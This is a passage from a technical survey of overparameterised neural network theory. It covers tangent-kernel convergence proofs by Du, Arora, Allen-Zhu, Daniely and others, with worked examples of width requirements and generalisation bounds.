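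A different distribution of hidden weights helps far more. If the weights are standard normal and the inputs have length 1, the average of σ(w·x)w₁w₂ for the ReLU is exactly x₁x₂/√(2π), in any dimension. In Daniely's scaling, x₁x₂ then has a kernel norm of at most √π, about 1.8. For other polynomials, one can expand the conjugate kernel in powers of ρ = x·x′, which gives 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + …. This expansion implies that every polynomial of degree 2 in ten variables with coefficients of size at most 1 has a norm of at most about 15. Daniely's width condition then requires about 10¹¹ neurons for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That is still absurdly many for 66 unknown coefficients, but it shows that the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ has little to do with how difficult the polynomials are.

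### Logical formulas

Daniely's corollary covers polynomials of any constant degree whose coefficient vector has norm at most a fixed power of d. The network has bias terms, and its width and the number of training steps are polynomial in d/ε, with unspecified exponents. With the hinge or logistic loss, the corollary extends to several classes of logical formulas that are standard test cases in learning theory, where each input is a list of d values, +1 for true and −1 for false.

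Conjunctions, such as "x₁ and x₃ and not x₇", are the simplest class. The degree-1 polynomial x₁ + x₃ − x₇ − 2 equals 1 if all three conditions hold and is at most −1 otherwise, so its hinge loss is zero.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of conjunctions, called its terms. If each term has at most q literals (variables or negated variables), for each term there is a polynomial of degree at most q that is 1 if the term holds and 0 otherwise. For "x₁ and x₃", this polynomial is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₃)/4. Adding these polynomials over all terms, doubling the sum and subtracting 1 gives a polynomial that is at least 1 if some term holds and −1 if none does. Its degree is at most q, however many terms there are.

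DNF formulas with a constant number of terms also qualify, even if the terms are long. For example, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" is equivalent to the conjunctive normal form (CNF) formula "(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)", where each clause has only as many literals as the original had terms. The negation of such a CNF formula is a DNF with short terms, so a low-degree polynomial again suffices. The same argument in reverse covers CNF formulas with a constant number of clauses.

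Daniely remarks that these classes make up a considerable fraction of those that any known method can learn in polynomial time. The learnable classes that the corollary does not cover include parities, which depend on whether an even or odd number of chosen inputs are true; decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules; and threshold functions of constant-degree polynomials whose coefficients can be arbitrarily large.

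### Target networks with smooth activations

A function with a rapidly converging power series is close to a low-degree polynomial, so one can hope for similar guarantees for other smooth functions. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, proved one for targets that are themselves small neural networks. With one output, their target is

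F(x) = Σᵢ bᵢ φᵢ(vᵢ·x)(v′ᵢ·x),

a sum of p terms with smooth activations φᵢ, vectors vᵢ and v′ᵢ of length 1, and coefficients bᵢ of size at most 1. The inputs have length 1 and their last coordinate is always ½. If every v′ᵢ points along that coordinate, the second factor is constant, and F is an ordinary two-layer network.

Stochastic gradient descent trains only the hidden weights of a wide two-layer ReLU network, leaving its random output weights and biases fixed. If the loss is convex with slope at most 1, then for any distribution of inputs, the expected loss averaged over the run is within ε of that of the best such target. This takes on the order of S²p²/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, with one example per step. Here S measures the complexity of the activations. For φ(z) = Σ cᵢzⁱ, S is a constant times Σ (i + 1)^1.75 |cᵢ|. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest 10⁴ as a sufficient value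 for the constant, which multiplies the number of steps by 10⁸ because S is squared.

For the exponential, sine, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent functions, the required width is polynomial in p and 1/ε, again with unspecified exponents. The bounds on width and steps do not contain d, because the complexity measure depends on the power series of a function of one variable, not on the number of monomials in d variables. The theorem gives no efficient guarantee for ReLU targets, because the complexity of smooth functions that approximate a ReLU to accuracy ε grows exponentially in 1/ε.

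Allen-Zhu and colleagues contrast their result with Daniely's, which essentially relies on training the output weights. Their two-layer theorem does rely on training the hidden weights, but the proof still compares the network with fixed random features. It replaces the network by a "pseudo network" in which each neuron keeps the on/off state it had at initialisation:

g(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ (wᵣ·x + bᵣ) 1[wᵣ⁰·x + bᵣ ≥ 0].

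Apart from a fixed offset, this is a linear predictor on the gradient features, so its loss is convex.

The proof is then similar to the one for polynomials. An integral formula expresses φ(v·x), up to an error of ε, as the average of 1[w·x + b ≥ 0] h(w·v, b) over random w and b, for a suitable bounded function h. This step uses Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution, in place of the Legendre polynomials. Sampling m neurons turns the average into a finite sum. For a fixed target and ε, each neuron's hidden weights need to move only by order 1/m to represent this sum. In a wide network, such small movements switch few neurons on or off, so the real network stays close to the pseudo network. The "going beyond" in the title refers to the paper's three-layer theorem, where two trained hidden layers interact and the problem is no longer convex.

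### Gradient descent with projection

None of these theorems was designed to make the best possible use of the data. In *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, Yang and Li (2026) obtain a nearly optimal error rate, but under narrower assumptions and with a modified training algorithm. The inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, the labels are the values of a polynomial of known degree k plus random noise, and the loss is the squared loss.

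The model is a ReLU network with paired initialisation and output weights fixed at ±1. Yang and Li add m further features, 1[wᵣ⁰·x ≥ 0], each with a trainable weight. Trainable biases would contribute the same features in the linear approximation. Without these features, the tangent kernel has no components of odd degree greater than 1, so the network could not learn a general cubic polynomial in this regime.

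Before training, the algorithm computes the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel and its r leading eigenvectors, where r is the dimension of the space of polynomials of degree at most k on the sphere. For d = 10 and k = 2, r is 65, one fewer than the 66 monomials of degree at most 2, because x₁² + … + x₁₀² always equals 1 on the sphere. At each step, the algorithm projects the vector of n training errors onto the span of these eigenvectors and uses the projection in place of the errors in the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent would gradually fit the other n − r directions too, which contain mostly noise when the target is a polynomial of degree k.

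After about n/dᵏ steps, the expected squared error is of order log(4/δ)·dᵏ/n. No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than dᵏ/n for every such polynomial, so the rate is minimax optimal apart from the factor log(4/δ). Yang and Li compare this with an earlier guarantee of order √(dᵏ/n). If dᵏ/n is 0.01, then √(dᵏ/n) is 0.1, ignoring constants.

The theorem requires the number of examples n to be at least of order log(4/δ)·d²ᵏ and the width to be of order (n/dᵏ)^12.5 · d^2.5, so the required width increases with the amount of data. For d = 10, k = 2 and n = 10,000, the width formula gives about 3 × 10²⁷ neurons.

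The theorem also assumes that the target's kernel norm stays below a constant. The kernel's eigenvalue for degree k is of order d⁻ᵏ, so this assumption limits the mean square of the target's degree-k part to order d⁻ᵏ. With the smallest permitted number of examples, the guaranteed error is also of order d⁻ᵏ, and a predictor that ignored the degree-k part would do about as well. The number of examples n must be well above d²ᵏ for the guarantee to show that the network learns that part.

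Yang and Li's proof shows that the hidden weights stay near their initial values and that the trained network stays uniformly close to a function in the tangent kernel's space, although they describe their method as feature learning that goes beyond the usual tangent-kernel limit. When the degree is known, the projection depends only on the inputs and the fixed kernel, not on the labels. The gain comes from restricting a kernel method to the right subspace. When the degree is unknown, they propose training once for each candidate degree and comparing the errors. As written, this procedure measures error against the noise-free target values, which a learner with noisy labels does not have.

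*Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (Yang, 2025) obtains the rate dᵏ/n using a specially designed activation with a separate adjustable component for each degree. One gradient step selects the degree from the data, and the rest of training fits only the output weights on fixed random features.

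## Du and colleagues' 2018 theorem: reaching zero training error

The guarantees so far show that the trained network is at most slightly worse than the best function in some class. They do not explain why a large network's training error falls all the way to zero, even with random labels. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives the training error of a wide two-layer ReLU network to zero for almost any set of training inputs and any bounded labels. Their theorem does not involve a target class.

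Earlier work on this question studied the shape of the loss. In 2016 Soudry and Carmon showed that once md is at least n, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, ten neurons are enough. But the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, and it is hard to show that gradient descent ends at a point where the loss is differentiable. Du and colleagues instead analyzed the training process, tracking the network's n predictions rather than its md hidden weights.

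### The statement

The ReLU network and its random initialisation are those of the first section, and the output weights of ±1 stay fixed. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the squared loss, using all n examples at every step. The conditions, apart from constant factors, are these:

- Every input has length 1, and no two inputs are parallel.
- Every label has size at most a fixed constant.
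- The width m is at least n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).
- The step size η is at most λ0/n².

Here λ0 is the least eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix H^∞ for the gradient features. Its entries are xᵢ·xⱼ(π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π), where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs. Let u(k) be the vector of the n predictions after k steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights,

‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)ᵏ ‖u(0) − y‖² for every k.

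The error therefore falls geometrically, so the number of steps needed to reach a squared error of ε grows like log(1/ε). The required width does not depend on ε, whereas in Daniely's theorem it grows like 1/ε⁴ and the guarantee covers only a limited period of training.

The theorem implies nothing about test error, because it applies equally to true labels and to labels chosen by coin flips, and no method can predict new coin flips. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues noted that the early convergence proofs do not distinguish between these two cases, and they refined the argument to take account of the labels.

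### An equation for the predictions

The proof starts with gradient flow. Under the squared loss, neuron r moves with velocity

dwᵣ/dt = (aᵣ/√m) Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ) xⱼ 1[wᵣ·xⱼ ≥ 0].

Summing the effects of all neurons on each prediction, with aᵣ² = 1, gives the tangent-kernel equation of the first section, restricted to the training inputs:

du/dt = H(t)(y − u),

where Hᵢⱼ(t) is xᵢ·xⱼ multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are on for both xᵢ and xⱼ at time t. The hidden weights enter H(t) only through the activation pattern, so a neuron can move without changing H(t) as long as it does not switch on or off for any training input.

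The squared error then changes at the rate

d‖y − u‖²/dt = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u).

A Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the error can never grow. It could still stall at a positive value if H(t) had a zero eigenvalue or came close to having one. If the least eigenvalue of H(t) stays at or above λ0/2, the error cannot stall, because

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖².

The rest of the proof shows that the eigenvalue does stay above this level.

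### Two training examples

For two examples at an angle θ, H^∞ has diagonal entries ½ and off-diagonal entries h = cos θ (π − θ)/(2π). Its eigenvalues are ½ + h and ½ − h. If H(t) stays equal to H^∞ and θ is acute, the sum of the two prediction errors shrinks at the rate ½ + h, and their difference shrinks at the slower rate ½ − h, which is λ0.

| Angle | h | λ0 | Time for the difference to shrink tenfold |
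|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0 | 1/2 | 4.6 |
| 60 degrees | 1/6 | 1/3 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 radian (5.7 degrees) | 0.482 | 0.018 | 126 |

When the angle between two inputs is 0.1 radian, only about 3% of neurons are on for one input and off for the other. The rest are off for both or respond to both in nearly the same way, so the network is slow to learn different labels for the two inputs. The required width contains the factor 1/λ0⁴, so reducing the angle from 90 degrees to 0.1 radian multiplies the width by about 550,000.

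The λ0 of a training set is at most the λ0 of any pair of examples in it, so if two inputs are 0.1 radian apart, λ0 is at most 0.018. With n inputs on a circle, some pair must lie within an angle of 2π/n, which limits λ0 to about 1/n. Then n⁶/λ0⁴ grows at least as fast as n¹⁰. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular and λ0 falls more slowly. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids assuming that the least eigenvalue is positive, on the ground that it tends to zero as the training set grows.

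### Why λ0 is positive

For any vector v of n coefficients,

vᵀH^∞v = E‖Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢ 1[w·xᵢ ≥ 0]‖²,

with the expectation over a random neuron w. If λ0 were zero, some nonzero v would make this expectation zero, and the sum inside would vanish for almost every w. Du and colleagues show that this is impossible when no two inputs are parallel.

Each input xᵢ defines a hyperplane w·xᵢ = 0 in the space of hidden weights, where neurons switch on or off for that input. Since no two inputs are parallel, these hyperplanes are all different, and each contains a point that lies on none of the others. When w crosses the hyperplane of xᵢ at such a point, only the term for xᵢ in the sum changes, and it jumps by vᵢxᵢ. The sum is zero on both sides, so vᵢxᵢ = 0 and hence vᵢ = 0. This holds for every i, which contradicts the assumption that v is nonzero.

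"Parallel" here includes opposite directions, because x and −x share a boundary. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a training set of just two exactly opposite inputs has λ0 = ½. But many opposite pairs do cause a problem. Because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of the d coordinates of x, so it cannot match arbitrary values on more than d pairs.

A positive λ0 also guarantees that some linear predictor of bounded norm fits the labels exactly, as explained in the first section. But the proof gives no lower bound on λ0, so it does not show how large this norm or the required width can be.

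### How much the Gram matrix can change

At initialisation, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation, and it implies that all n² entries are within order √(log(n/δ)/m) of their infinite-width values. The matrix H(0) as a whole then differs from its infinite-width limit by at most n times this amount. A width of order n² log(n/δ)/λ0² is therefore enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) above ¾λ0, whereas the theorem requires a width that grows as n⁶.

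Suppose training has moved every neuron by less than R. Since the inputs have length 1, a neuron can have switched for xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started within R of zero. The chance of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.

The entry Hᵢⱼ changes only through neurons that switch for xᵢ or for xⱼ, so its expected change is at most about 1.6R. Over all n² entries the expected total is at most 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total change is therefore at most 1.6n²R/δ, and this is no more than λ0/4 if

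R = 0.16 δλ0/n².

As long as every neuron stays within this distance of its start, the least eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2.

The random initialization affects both which neurons start near a boundary and the direction each neuron moves during training. The argument still holds because it counts every neuron that starts close enough to a boundary to switch, whether or not it ever does. One event of probability 1 − δ therefore covers all possible movements shorter than R. With 100 examples and λ0 = δ = 0.1, however, R is only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, while a neuron in 100 dimensions starts with a weight vector of length about 10.

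### Small movement and fast decay

The velocity formula limits how far the neurons go. Each term in the sum has length at most |yⱼ − uⱼ|, so no neuron moves faster than

(1/√m) Σⱼ |yⱼ − uⱼ| ≤ √(n/m) ‖y − u‖.

If the error decays at the guaranteed rate, this speed limit shrinks like exp(−λ0t/2). Adding up the movement over an infinitely long run then gives a finite distance,

R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0).

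Du and colleagues' printed formula for gradient flow lacks the factor 2, but this omission does not affect the order of the required width. Widening the network shrinks R′ but leaves R unchanged, so R′ is smaller than R in a wide enough network.

The proof must show together that the error decays fast and that the neurons stay close to their initial values, because each claim relies on the other. Suppose that some neuron reaches the distance R from its initial value, and consider the first time this happens. Until then every neuron is within R, so the least eigenvalue of H(t) is at least λ0/2 and the error decays at the guaranteed rate. But then no neuron can have moved further than R′, which is less than R, a contradiction. So no neuron ever reaches the distance R, and both claims hold for all time. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) includes this first-exit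 argument in a computer-checked proof for smooth activations, which exclude the ReLU.

Unlike Jacot and colleagues' infinite-width result, Du and colleagues' argument covers finite networks with the ReLU and has no time limit.

### The sixth power of n

The width condition is the inequality R′ < R solved for m. Apart from constants, it comes to

m > n⁵ ‖y − u(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²).

The initial predictions are random with mean 0 and variance ½, so ‖y − u(0)‖² has an expectation of order n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this bound into the width requirement gives a width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

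Four of the six factors of n come from the bound on the Gram matrix, which adds up the changes in all n² entries as if they reinforced one another. The fifth comes from the bound on how fast the neurons move, and the sixth from the initial error. Paired initialisation would set the initial predictions to zero, which would reduce ‖y − u(0)‖² to ‖y‖² and remove one factor of 1/δ.

With 100 examples and λ0 = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁹ neurons before any constant factor. Du and colleagues chose the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean and expected sharper ones to reduce the required width. Later proofs did reduce it.

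### Steps of finite size

Gradient descent takes discrete steps, so a neuron can cross a boundary during a step, and the predictions can overshoot the labels. The proof for this case uses induction, assuming the claimed error bound for all steps up to the kth and deriving it for the next one. Under that assumption, a geometric series bounds the sum of the gradient lengths so far, which keeps every neuron within 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0) of its start, twice the bound for gradient flow.

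For each input, Du and colleagues set apart the neurons that start within R of its boundary. All other neurons keep their on/off state for that input, so their part of the prediction is exactly linear in the weights and changes almost as it does under gradient flow. The neurons near the boundary may switch, but there are few of them, and none can change its output by more than the distance it moves. The new squared error is therefore at most the old one multiplied by

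1 − ηλ0 + (terms for neurons near a boundary) + η²n².

The last term accounts for overshooting. It must be smaller than ηλ0, so the step size has to be of order λ0/n². Reducing the squared error to a fraction ε of its initial value then takes on the order of (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps.

This step size is very conservative. If H stayed fixed at H^∞, its largest eigenvalue would be at most the sum of its diagonal entries, n/2, and gradient descent would converge with any step size below 4/n. For n = 100 and λ0 = 0.1, that limit is 0.04, while the theorem's formula without its constant gives 0.00001.

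### Li and Liang's observation about activation patterns

The idea of tracking activation patterns comes from Li and Liang's *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018). They observed that a given neuron in a wider network is less likely to switch for a given example within a fixed number of steps. Their theorem concerns classification with the cross-entropy loss, which generalises the logistic loss to several classes. The data form clusters that are small compared with the distance between clusters of different classes. As in Du and colleagues' theorem, only the hidden weights change during training.

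Li and Liang compare the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", which they compute as if every neuron kept its initial on/off state. They prove that the pseudo gradient is large for many neurons as long as the classification error is large, and that the two gradients agree for most neurons over a limited number of steps. Each of those steps lowers the loss by a definite amount.

Their width depends on the desired accuracy because they bound the neurons' movement by a constant maximum speed times the number of steps, and this bound grows for as long as training continues. At any width, the comparison with the pseudo gradient is therefore valid only for a limited time. In the simplified case where each cluster is a single point, their measure of squared error, averaged over this period, falls to order 1/√m. Bringing the error down to ε then takes a width of order 1/ε⁴ when the number of clusters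 and their separation are fixed, and no finite width guarantees an error of zero.

Du and colleagues avoid this because, with the squared loss and a positive smallest eigenvalue, the loss falls at a rate proportional to its current value, so the neurons slow down fast enough that their total movement stays bounded. The squared loss also reaches zero at finite predictions, whereas the cross-entropy and logistic losses do not, so their gradients never quite vanish.

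Li and Liang's theorem is stronger on test error. For clustered data, it guarantees a small error on new examples when the number of training examples is polynomial in the number of classes and clusters, the inverse separation and 1/ε. The bound does not depend on the input dimension d. Li and Liang can also treat every training example as its own cluster. The network then fits arbitrary labels, but its width must be polynomial in the number of examples.

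### Experiments on movement and switching

Li and Liang trained networks on 1,000 synthetic examples in 1,000 dimensions, with ten classes of two clusters each. Test accuracy quickly approached 100%, while fewer than 10% of the on/off states differed from their initial values and the hidden weights moved by less than 10% of their initial norm. They found the same trends, though weaker, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both effects became clearer as the width increased.

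Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on data with no structure. They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, drew random labels from a standard normal distribution, and ran gradient descent for 100 epochs with a fixed step size. In wider networks, the training error fell faster, a smaller share of the mn on/off states changed, and the maximum distance any neuron moved was smaller.

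The proof predicts the last two trends but not the first, because the rate it guarantees does not depend on the width. Du and colleagues suggest that H(t) is more stable in a wider network and so has a larger least eigenvalue.

The experiment could not test the width condition itself, because λ0 is about ¼ for inputs like these, which makes n⁶/λ0⁴ alone about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Random labels are also easy to fit in this setting. With as many dimensions as examples, random inputs are almost surely linearly independent, so even a linear function of x can fit any labels exactly.

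### Training both layers and deeper networks

Du and colleagues extended the gradient-flow theorem to networks in which the output weights train as well. The equation for the predictions becomes

du/dt = (H(t) + G(t))(y − u),

where G(t) is the Gram matrix of the current hidden outputs. Since G(t) has no negative eigenvalues, it cannot slow the decay, and the same rate holds. The proof must also keep the output weights close to ±1, because H(t) now depends on their squares. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the width. The theorem does not show that training both layers is faster, although the proof would give a faster rate if the least eigenvalue of G(t) were bounded away from zero.

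*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies the same approach to deeper networks with smooth activations. Apart from quantities that depend on the data, such as the least eigenvalue, the required width is of order n⁴ times a factor exponential in the depth. For residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, that factor is only the square of the depth. With one hidden layer, the smooth activation lowers the power of n from six to four.

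At about the same time, *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved convergence for deep ReLU networks. The width it requires is polynomial in n, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs, with n and the depth each raised to a power of about 30. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song objected that the rival proof shows that the smallest eigenvalue is positive but not how small it can be, so the width that proof requires might not be polynomial in the inverse distance. The two-layer theorem also leaves open how small the eigenvalue can be.

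## Arora and colleagues' 2019 analysis: labels, speed and test error

Du and colleagues' theorem treats all labels alike, so it cannot explain why networks trained on true labels predict well on new data, or why they fit random labels more slowly, as Zhang and colleagues observed in 2017. Arora and colleagues traced both effects to the relation between the labels and the Gram matrix H^∞. They used the same ReLU network, with output weights fixed at ±1, and labels of size at most 1, but they drew the initial hidden weights from a standard normal distribution and multiplied them by a small number κ.

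### Each part of the error shrinks at its own rate

With small initial weights, the predictions start near zero, so the vector of n errors is initially close to the label vector y. In a wide network, each step of gradient descent multiplies this error vector by nearly the same matrix, I − ηH^∞, where I is the identity matrix. This is the discrete-time version of the equation for the predictions.

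The matrix H^∞ has n perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1, each a pattern of labels that the matrix only rescales, by its eigenvalue λᵢ. Splitting y into its components along these patterns gives

‖y − u(k)‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)² ) ± ε.

Du and colleagues' bound in effect assumes that every component of the error shrinks as slowly as the slowest one. In Arora and colleagues' analysis, the network quickly fits labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Independent random ±1 labels are spread evenly across the eigenvectors on average, because (vᵢ·y)² has expectation 1 for every i, so much of their error is in directions that the network fits slowly.

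In the previous section's example of two inputs 0.1 radian apart, the label vector lies entirely along the fast eigenvector if the labels are equal and entirely along the slow one if they are opposite. The network therefore fits equal labels about 54 times faster than opposite ones.

The formula requires κ to be at most of order εδ/√n and the width to be at least of order n⁷/(λ0⁴κ²δ⁴ε²). With the largest permitted κ, the required width is of order n⁸/(λ0⁴δ⁶ε⁴), which depends on the accuracy ε, unlike Du and colleagues' condition. Reducing κ brings the initial predictions closer to zero but also leaves more neurons close to switching on or off, which is why κ² appears in the denominator.

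The least eigenvalue predicts training speed poorly on large datasets. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the convergence rate guaranteed by the least eigenvalue tends to zero as n grows, for a fixed input distribution and a loss averaged over the examples. But if the target function is a combination of finitely many of the kernel's eigenfunctions (the infinite-data counterparts of the vᵢ), the training error falls to order 1/√n at a rate that does not depend on n.

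### From distance travelled to test error

The same decomposition shows how far the weights move. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the gradient features of the n training inputs, scaled so that ZᵀZ is the Gram matrix H at initialisation. If the features stayed frozen, step k would move the hidden weights by ηZ(I − ηH)ᵏy. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series with sum ZH⁻¹y, and the squared length of this vector is

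yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ.

This is the squared norm of the smallest linear predictor that fits the labels, as in the first section. Gradient descent finds that predictor without an explicit penalty on size. The formula also shows that the slowest components to learn require the most movement.

Du and colleagues had bounded the movement of each neuron separately. Across all m neurons, their bound allows a total distance of order n/(λ0√δ) for any labels. Arora and colleagues proved that the real network's weights move a total distance of at most √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y), plus errors that become negligible when κ is small and the network is wide enough.

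A network that stays within a small distance B of its initial weights has a limited ability to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures this ability by replacing the labels with a vector s of random signs and asking how well the best function in a class can match them:

(1/n) E[ max over f of Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For linear predictors on the gradient features, the maximum is B‖Zs‖. Each column of Z has squared length about ½, because about half the neurons are on for any input. The average of ‖Zs‖ is therefore at most about √(n/2), and the complexity is at most about B/√(2n). By a standard theorem, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity, plus a term of order 1/√n for unlucky samples. Since the training loss is close to zero, setting B = √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y) gives

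test loss ≤ √(2yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ0δ))/n)).

The standard theorem concerns a class chosen before seeing the data, but B depends on the labels. The proof therefore applies the theorem to every whole-number radius up to order √(n/λ0), which adds only the logarithm in the second term. Neurons that switch on or off add a further error, which vanishes as the width grows.

Training uses the squared loss, but the bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that has slope at most 1 and is zero for an exact prediction. With ±1 labels, the bound also limits the share of misclassified examples. The theorem assumes that a random training set has a least eigenvalue of at least λ0 with high probability. It requires κ to be at most of order λ0δ/n, the width to be at least 1/κ² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ, and the number of training steps to be at least of order log(n/δ)/(ηλ0). The width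 does not appear in the bound, and one can compute the main term from the training data without training a network.

### The main term in small cases

For two inputs, let h again be the off-diagonal entry of H^∞. The main term is √(2/(½ + h)) if both labels are 1, and √(2/(½ − h)) if one is 1 and the other is −1.

| Angle between the inputs | Equal labels | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 2 | 2 |
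| 60 degrees | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 0.1 radian | 1.43 | 10.4 |

All these values exceed 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing for two examples. Whether it becomes useful with more examples depends on how yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y grows with n. For n almost identical inputs that share the label 1, that quantity stays near 2, and the main term is about 2/√n, or 0.06 for 1,000 examples. For n perpendicular inputs, the kernel value between any two different inputs is zero, so fitting one example has no effect on the prediction for another. H^∞ is then half the identity matrix, and the main term is 2 for any ±1 labels and any n.

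Random labels give a large main term. If the labels are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the expected value of yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y is the sum of all 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n/2, so this sum is at least 2n. The mean square of the main term is therefore at least 4, whatever the inputs.

### Experiments with partly random labels

Arora and colleagues tested both results on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They scaled every image to length 1 and labelled the two classes 1 and −1. The network had 10,000 hidden neurons and κ = 0.01. They trained the hidden weights by full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 until the loss converged.

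Arora and colleagues compared training speed on true labels, random labels and worst-case labels, which were given by the eigenvector of H^∞ with the smallest eigenvalue. On both datasets the network fitted the true labels fastest and the worst-case labels extremely slowly. The eigenvalues of H^∞ fell off quickly. True labels lay largely along the leading eigenvectors, while random labels had nearly uniform projections on all the eigenvectors.

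To check the test-error bound, they randomized a growing share of the labels in both the training and test data. The bound's main term rose with that share and nearly matched the trend in test error. These networks were far narrower than the theorems require, since n⁷ alone is 10²⁸ here. The experiments therefore suggest that the formulas remain informative well outside the proven range.

The agreement is only in the trend. If 20% of the labels are random, about 10% are wrong, and a predictor that always named the true class would have a test error of about 10%. But by the same calculation as for fully random labels, this noise alone raises the mean square of the main term to at least about 1.4, so the bound exceeds 1 however many examples there are.

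Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, list this bound among several that fail once the labels contain independent noise. They also proved a more general limit for linear regression with the smallest predictor that fits the data. It applies to any bound that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and the confidence level, and that does not worsen sharply as examples are added. For some well-behaved distributions, any such bound stays above a positive constant at most sample sizes, even though the predictor's true excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

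### Functions with a guaranteed low test error

If the labels are the values of a function g and yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y stays below some number M for every n, then about M/ε² examples bring the test loss down to order ε. To find such functions, one can expand the kernel in powers of ρ = x·x′:

ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(12π) + …

A term cρᵖ with c > 0 lets the kernel represent (β·x)ᵖ, for any vector β, with norm at most ‖β‖ᵖ/√c. The expansion contains ρ and all even powers but no higher odd ones, the same gap that led Yang and Li to add extra features. Arora and colleagues therefore obtain a bound for α(β·x)ᵖ when p is 1 or even:

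√(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ.

For a sum of such functions the bounds add up, so the theorem covers:

- linear functions β·x;
- quadratic functions xᵀAx, with a bound proportional to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A;
- two-layer networks whose activation is an even power;
- cos(β·x) − 1, and φ(β·x) with φ(z) = z·arctan(z/2) and ‖β‖ ≤ 1.

The last function falls outside Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which needs the power series to converge at much larger arguments.

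None of these bounds contains the dimension d, but the targets become small in high dimensions. For β of length 1 and inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the average size of β·x is about 0.8/√d, and the average of (β·x)² is 1/d. With the constants from the expansion, the main term is at most √(8/n) for the linear function and √(4π/n) for the square. It falls below the error of always predicting zero only when n exceeds about 12.5d for the linear function and 12.6d² for the square. In 100 dimensions, these thresholds are about 1,250 and 126,000 examples.

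### Uniform closeness to a kernel predictor

The bound limits the test error but does not show whether the network could do better than a kernel method on the same data. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, compared the two predictors directly. They trained both layers of a ReLU network whose output has no 1/√m factor. The hidden weight vectors are initially drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and the output weights start at ±b for a small b. In the comparison model, which has the same initial weights, they trained only the output layer, so it is a linear predictor on the fixed neuron features.

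For b = 1/√m, the outputs of the two models differ by at most order 1/(λ√m) at every input throughout training, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the conjugate kernel's Gram matrix, divided by n. The hidden weights' contribution to the tangent kernel is multiplied by b² = 1/m, so the output layer finishes training first, as in Andoni and colleagues' proof. For fixed data, the difference between the models vanishes as the width grows, and so does any advantage of the network over the kernel method.

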